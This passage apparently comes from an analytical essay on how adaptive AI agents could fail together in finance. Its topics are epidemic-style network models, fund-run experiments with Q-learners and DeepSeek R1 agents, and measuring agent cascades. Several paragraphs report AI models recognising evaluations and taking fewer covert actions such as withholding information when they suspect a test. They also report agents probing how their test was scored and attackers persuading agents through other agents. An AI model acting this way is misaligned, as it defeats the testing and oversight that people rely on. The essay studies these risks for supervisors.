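At the peak, about 90% of the population is still susceptible, and each case would infect 1.8 others if people resumed normal contacts. A forecaster who took 0.96 for a property of the disease would wrongly conclude that people could safely do so. The same mistake is possible with AI agents. If engineers disconnect a shared message board whenever errors appear and reconnect it when errors subside, the logs will show an *R* near 1, but the engineers will learn little from it about how the agents would behave if the board stayed on.

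People also replace the contacts they cut. Thilo Gross, Carlos Dommar D'Lima and Bernd Blasius (2006) modelled a network in which healthy members drop infected neighbours and link to healthy members instead, and recovery gives no immunity. Suppose members have 20 links on average, an infection crosses each link at a rate of 0.4 a week, and infections last a week. With fixed links, the first case would infect about 8 others. If healthy members instead replace each infected neighbour after about 19 hours, an infected member's links last about a tenth as long, so the first case infects only 0.8 others and the infection dies out.

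But their equations have a second stable outcome at the same rates, in which about 84% of members are infected. Links between two infected members stay in place, so a member who recovers is still surrounded by infected neighbours and has few healthy ones to turn to. The tipping point between the two outcomes is at roughly 28% infected. A network of agents that drop unreliable partners could therefore pass every test that plants a single error and still be unable to recover once a fault has reached most of them by another route, such as a bad model update.

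### Investors that run and investors that scatter

Since banks and people already adapt, the question about AI is whether it adapts differently. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank, replaced the investors in a standard model of a mutual fund with AI agents. (The views are those of the researchers, not the bank.) The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose. Each of the 30 either redeems a share now for a payment of 1 or stays until the fund's investments mature. The payment for staying depends on the strength of the economy, *θ*, which lies between 0 and 1, and on *W*, the number of others who redeem:

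payment for staying = 2*θ* · (50 − 1.25·*W*) / (50 − *W*)

The 1.25 is there because the fund has to sell assets cheaply to raise cash, so each redemption hurts those who stay. If *θ* is below 0.5, redeeming is better whatever the others do. If it is above 0.77, staying is better even if all the others redeem. In between, the right choice depends on what the others do. At a *θ* of 0.55, staying pays more only if at most 13 of the other 29 redeem. In theory, either a full run or no run is possible.

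Some of the agents were Q-learners, simple programs that learn by trial and error. Each one keeps a running estimate of what redeeming and staying pay, and after every round it moves the estimate for the choice it made a tenth of the way towards the latest payment. It usually picks the choice with the higher estimate but sometimes experiments, less often as time goes on. After 500,000 rounds, all 30 Q-learners redeemed when *θ* was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above.

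Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. Staying now paid the full return with probability *θ* and nothing otherwise. The average payment was the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages would not change anything. The Q-learners, however, kept redeeming together up to a *θ* of about 0.85, well inside the range where staying is better whatever the others do.

At a *θ* of 0.8, for example, staying pays 1.6 on average if everyone stays, and 1.05 even if all the others leave. But each default cuts a Q-learner's estimate of that payoff by a tenth, so five in a row would take it from 1.6 to 0.94, less than the certain payment of 1 for redeeming. The chance of five defaults in a row is only 1 in 3,125, but a Q-learner plays thousands of rounds. After such a run it redeems, and since it now rarely experiments, it never learns that staying was the better choice. A default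 also hits every investor who stayed, so the 30 tend to make this mistake together.

Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. When Anand and colleagues let investors recover 0.75 in a default and lowered the good payment to keep the average the same, the Q-learners stopped redeeming where staying was clearly better, at least during the experiment. Slower learning also delayed the runs, but the researchers thought it only postponed the problem.

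The language-model investors were 30 copies of DeepSeek's R1 model with identical instructions. Default risk barely affected them, because they worked out the average payment and compared it with 1. They all redeemed when the economy was weak and all stayed when it was strong. At middling strengths, some stayed because they expected the others to stay, while others redeemed because they assumed the worst or treated everyone else's choices as coin flips. The instructions gave them no reason to prefer any of these beliefs.

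The copies became more predictable when each received a slightly different private reading of *θ*. All of them now reasoned that the others would redeem below some cut-off, and their redemptions closely followed the theory. Fewer copies redeemed when the instructions described the same payments without mentioning a fund. Anand and colleagues suspect that training makes language models cautious about money.

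Counting models would have misled a supervisor here, because the 30 Q-learners that each learned separately all joined the run, while the population with one shared model and one shared prompt disagreed when it mattered most. In the single-factor model, the Q-learners' correlation would come from a shared history of losses, which no inventory of software would list. In a later summary, *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) contrast the Q-learners, which coordinate on an outcome that is bad for all of them, with pricing algorithms that learn to collude to their own benefit.

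Real trading systems are more elaborate than these Q-learners, and their owners would probably notice an investor that withdrew from a sound fund every time. The language models each made a single decision and had no chance to learn. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the type of AI matters than that any particular type is dangerous. Anand and colleagues want supervisors to collect data on which types firms use. Without that data, a stress test of AI investors would be hard to interpret.

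### Deference under stress

The Q-learners had at least lived through the same defaults. Nagaraj and Lee proved that agents can fail together without sharing anything except the conditions in which they talk to one another. In their model, each agent's harm is its own mistakes, which average *μ*, plus a fraction *λ* of the average harm done by the others. The fraction measures how much agents defer to their peers. In a large fleet, the average harm per agent is

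*μ* / (1 − *λ*)

If *λ* never changes, deference raises the average harm but doesn't make it more variable, because the agents' own mistakes still cancel out. Now suppose agents defer more under stress. In the researchers' example, *μ* is 0.15 and *λ* is 0.1 on calm days, so the average harm is 0.167. On the 3% of days that are stressful, *λ* rises to 0.6 and the average harm to 0.375. The average over the worst 5% of days is then 0.292, compared with 0.173 over all days, and adding agents doesn't reduce the gap.

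Using varied models would not help, because every agent in this example could already run on a different one. Splitting the agents into groups that don't talk to one another helps if stress hits the groups at different times. With 16 groups, the gap falls from about 0.12 to 0.023. But Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that a market-wide panic hits every group at once. The other remedy is to design the agents so that they don't become more deferential under stress.

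They describe the claim that deference rises under stress as an untested conjecture. The nearest evidence, which they summarise, is an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) that replaced finance professionals with language models in a study of herding, where each trader has a private signal and can see what earlier traders did. The models followed their own signal 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals, and were less likely to join a cascade. That suggests a low *λ*.

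But models told to maximise profit joined cascades when this was profitable, and sometimes when it wasn't. When the experimenters reversed the colours of the signals, making red good news and green bad, about a quarter of all decisions were plain errors, although the text still stated the probabilities in full. Firms that deploy trading agents will tell them to make money, so the less reassuring results may be closer to what happens in practice.

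Nagaraj and Lee suggest repeating the experiment but giving the agents less time, conflicting signals, or a larger penalty for being wrong alone. If the agents deferred no more than before, this source of correlation would disappear. The experiment would be fairly cheap and would show whether the theorem matters in practice.

### Attackers and models that recognise a test

The single-factor model takes the chance of a shared fault as given, but an attacker can make that chance depend on the size of the fleet. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) list malicious use among the ways AI can undermine financial stability. Suppose it costs $1 million to find a way into a foundation model, and the attacker can then steal $500 from each agent that runs on it. The attack is profitable only if more than 2,000 agents use the model. A clean record below that number would be no evidence that the model is safe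 above it, just as the bridge being steady with 150 people on it was no evidence that it would be steady with more.

Nagaraj and Lee reach a similar conclusion about an attacker whose gains, but not costs, grow with the size of the fleet. They also find that firms spend too little on prevention, because much of the benefit goes to other firms that the attack would have reached.

An attacker who can't break into agents may be able to persuade them to act. Suppose each compromised agent compromises 0.8 others through shared software and passwords, so that outbreaks die out. If it also persuades 0.4 others to take the harmful action by sending a plausible request, and persuaded agents can pass on the technical attack too, *R* is 1.2 and a large outbreak reaches about 31% of the fleet. An operator who had checked only the software would have thought the fleet was safe. If persuaded agents can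 pass on only the request, *R* is the larger of the two figures, 0.8, and outbreaks still die out. Nagaraj and Lee suggest limiting which agents can message which, and making sure that a request from another agent never carries the owner's authority.

AI models can also adapt to tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts from evaluations and real use and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, rated a random evaluation transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People scored 92%. Both did better on transcripts of agents using tools than on ordinary conversations. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well have caught up with people.

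There is some evidence that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions such as withholding information from their users. For OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often reasoned that they were probably being tested, and they took fewer covert actions when they thought so. The researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the improvement. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 went further by trying to find out how their test was scored.

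Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the cases it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see it break the rule in about 2% of all tests. If it also mistakes 10% of real cases for tests, it will break the rule in 9% of real cases. Running 10,000 tests instead of 100 would only give a more precise estimate of the 2% rate.

### Measuring the response directly

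Adaptive AI agents may nonetheless be easier to study than banks. A researcher can copy an agent, put it through a panic a thousand times and reset it after each one, which a supervisor can't do with a bank. Researchers can therefore measure how agents react instead of assuming it. This would also answer much of the Lucas critique. Lucas wanted models built on things that don't change with policy, such as people's preferences, which economists can only infer. A saved copy of an AI model stays the same when the policy changes, so a researcher can add a new rule to its instructions and see what it does.

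Baumann and Starnini showed that this can work in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (November 2026). They built networks of 1,000 agents, all running on the small open model Mistral 7B. Each agent saw a political post and the number of its contacts that had shared it, and decided whether to share it too. Before predicting what a network would do, the researchers questioned single agents. For each post, they asked an agent 200 times whether it would share the post if *m* of its *k* contacts had, for many values of *m* and *k*. The fraction of times it said yes is *f*(*m*, *k*).

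In a cascade, an agent decides again each time another contact shares the post. The chance that it has shared by the time *m* contacts have is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*(1, *k*)) · (1 − *f*(2, *k*)) · … · (1 − *f*(*m*, *k*))

If an agent has a 5% chance of sharing a post when one of its contacts has shared it, 10% when two have and 30% when three have, there is a 40% chance that it will have shared the post after the third. Baumann and Starnini put these probabilities into a standard theory of cascades on networks. The theory predicted quite accurately how far posts would spread among the 1,000 agents and how many initial sharers it took to set off a large cascade, though two of the four posts spread slightly earlier than predicted.

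The predictions were accurate only because the measurements recorded how many contacts each agent had. An agent almost never shared a post when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but when 20 of its 100 contacts had, it did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. When the researchers ignored this difference and gave every agent the same response to a given proportion of contacts sharing, the theory predicted that a tiny number of sharers would set off a large cascade in a network with hubs. In the simulations with real language-model agents, it took about 6% to 15% of the agents, depending on the post. No correction based on the network's shape could fix the error, because its size and even its direction varied from post to post.

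### How far measurement can go

The first difficulty is that the measurements go out of date when a model changes. Baumann and Starnini could keep their model unchanged because anyone can download it, but companies that sell access to a model can alter it overnight. Repeating the measurements need not cost much. Each post took about two million short questions, which would cost around $200 at 100 tokens (word fragments) per question and $1 per million tokens. But a mixed population needs separate measurements for each model, and possibly for each pair of models if agents react differently to different partners. Measuring every pair among ten models would take 100 sets of measurements per topic, repeated after every update. Regulators could make this manageable by requiring providers to keep old versions available and to announce changes.

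Making the measurement resemble real use is harder. Baumann and Starnini's agents had no memory and knew nothing about their contacts except how many had shared the post. The measurements covered everything the agents could react to, so the predictions were likely to succeed. Agents in real use also remember past dealings, follow their owners' instructions and read the reasons that others give. Each of these multiplies the number of situations to measure. Just ten relevant variables with five values each produce nearly ten million combinations.

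Leaving out a variable can distort the results, as happened with the number of contacts, and nobody knows beforehand which variables matter. When Anand and colleagues removed a few words about money, the number of agents that redeemed changed. Researchers could start from records of real situations instead of invented ones, which would also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. But records contain few crises, which are the situations a supervisor most wants to study.

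The people around the agents are the greatest difficulty, because nobody can copy or reset a person. Nagaraj and Lee point out that instructions, which the operator writes, determine how much an agent follows the crowd. Suppose experiments show that trading agents rarely herd, and a regulator relaxes its limits. If a few firms then earn more by telling their agents to follow the market, others will rewrite their instructions too, and the experiments will have tested agents that nobody uses any more. The Lucas critique still applies, but to the agents' owners rather than to the agents. The Bank of England's simulations of trading agents could have the same problem.

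Researchers could ask owners how they would respond, as the Bank asked firms in its system-wide exercise, but that exercise took 17 months to complete two rounds. Experiments on agents alone are therefore most useful for events that end before anybody can step in. A five-minute sell-off depends almost entirely on the agents and on instructions that people wrote earlier, and a laboratory can simulate it thousands of times. In a three-day run on a fund, by contrast, managers, clients and regulators have time to change their minds, and some of them will have read the results of the experiments.
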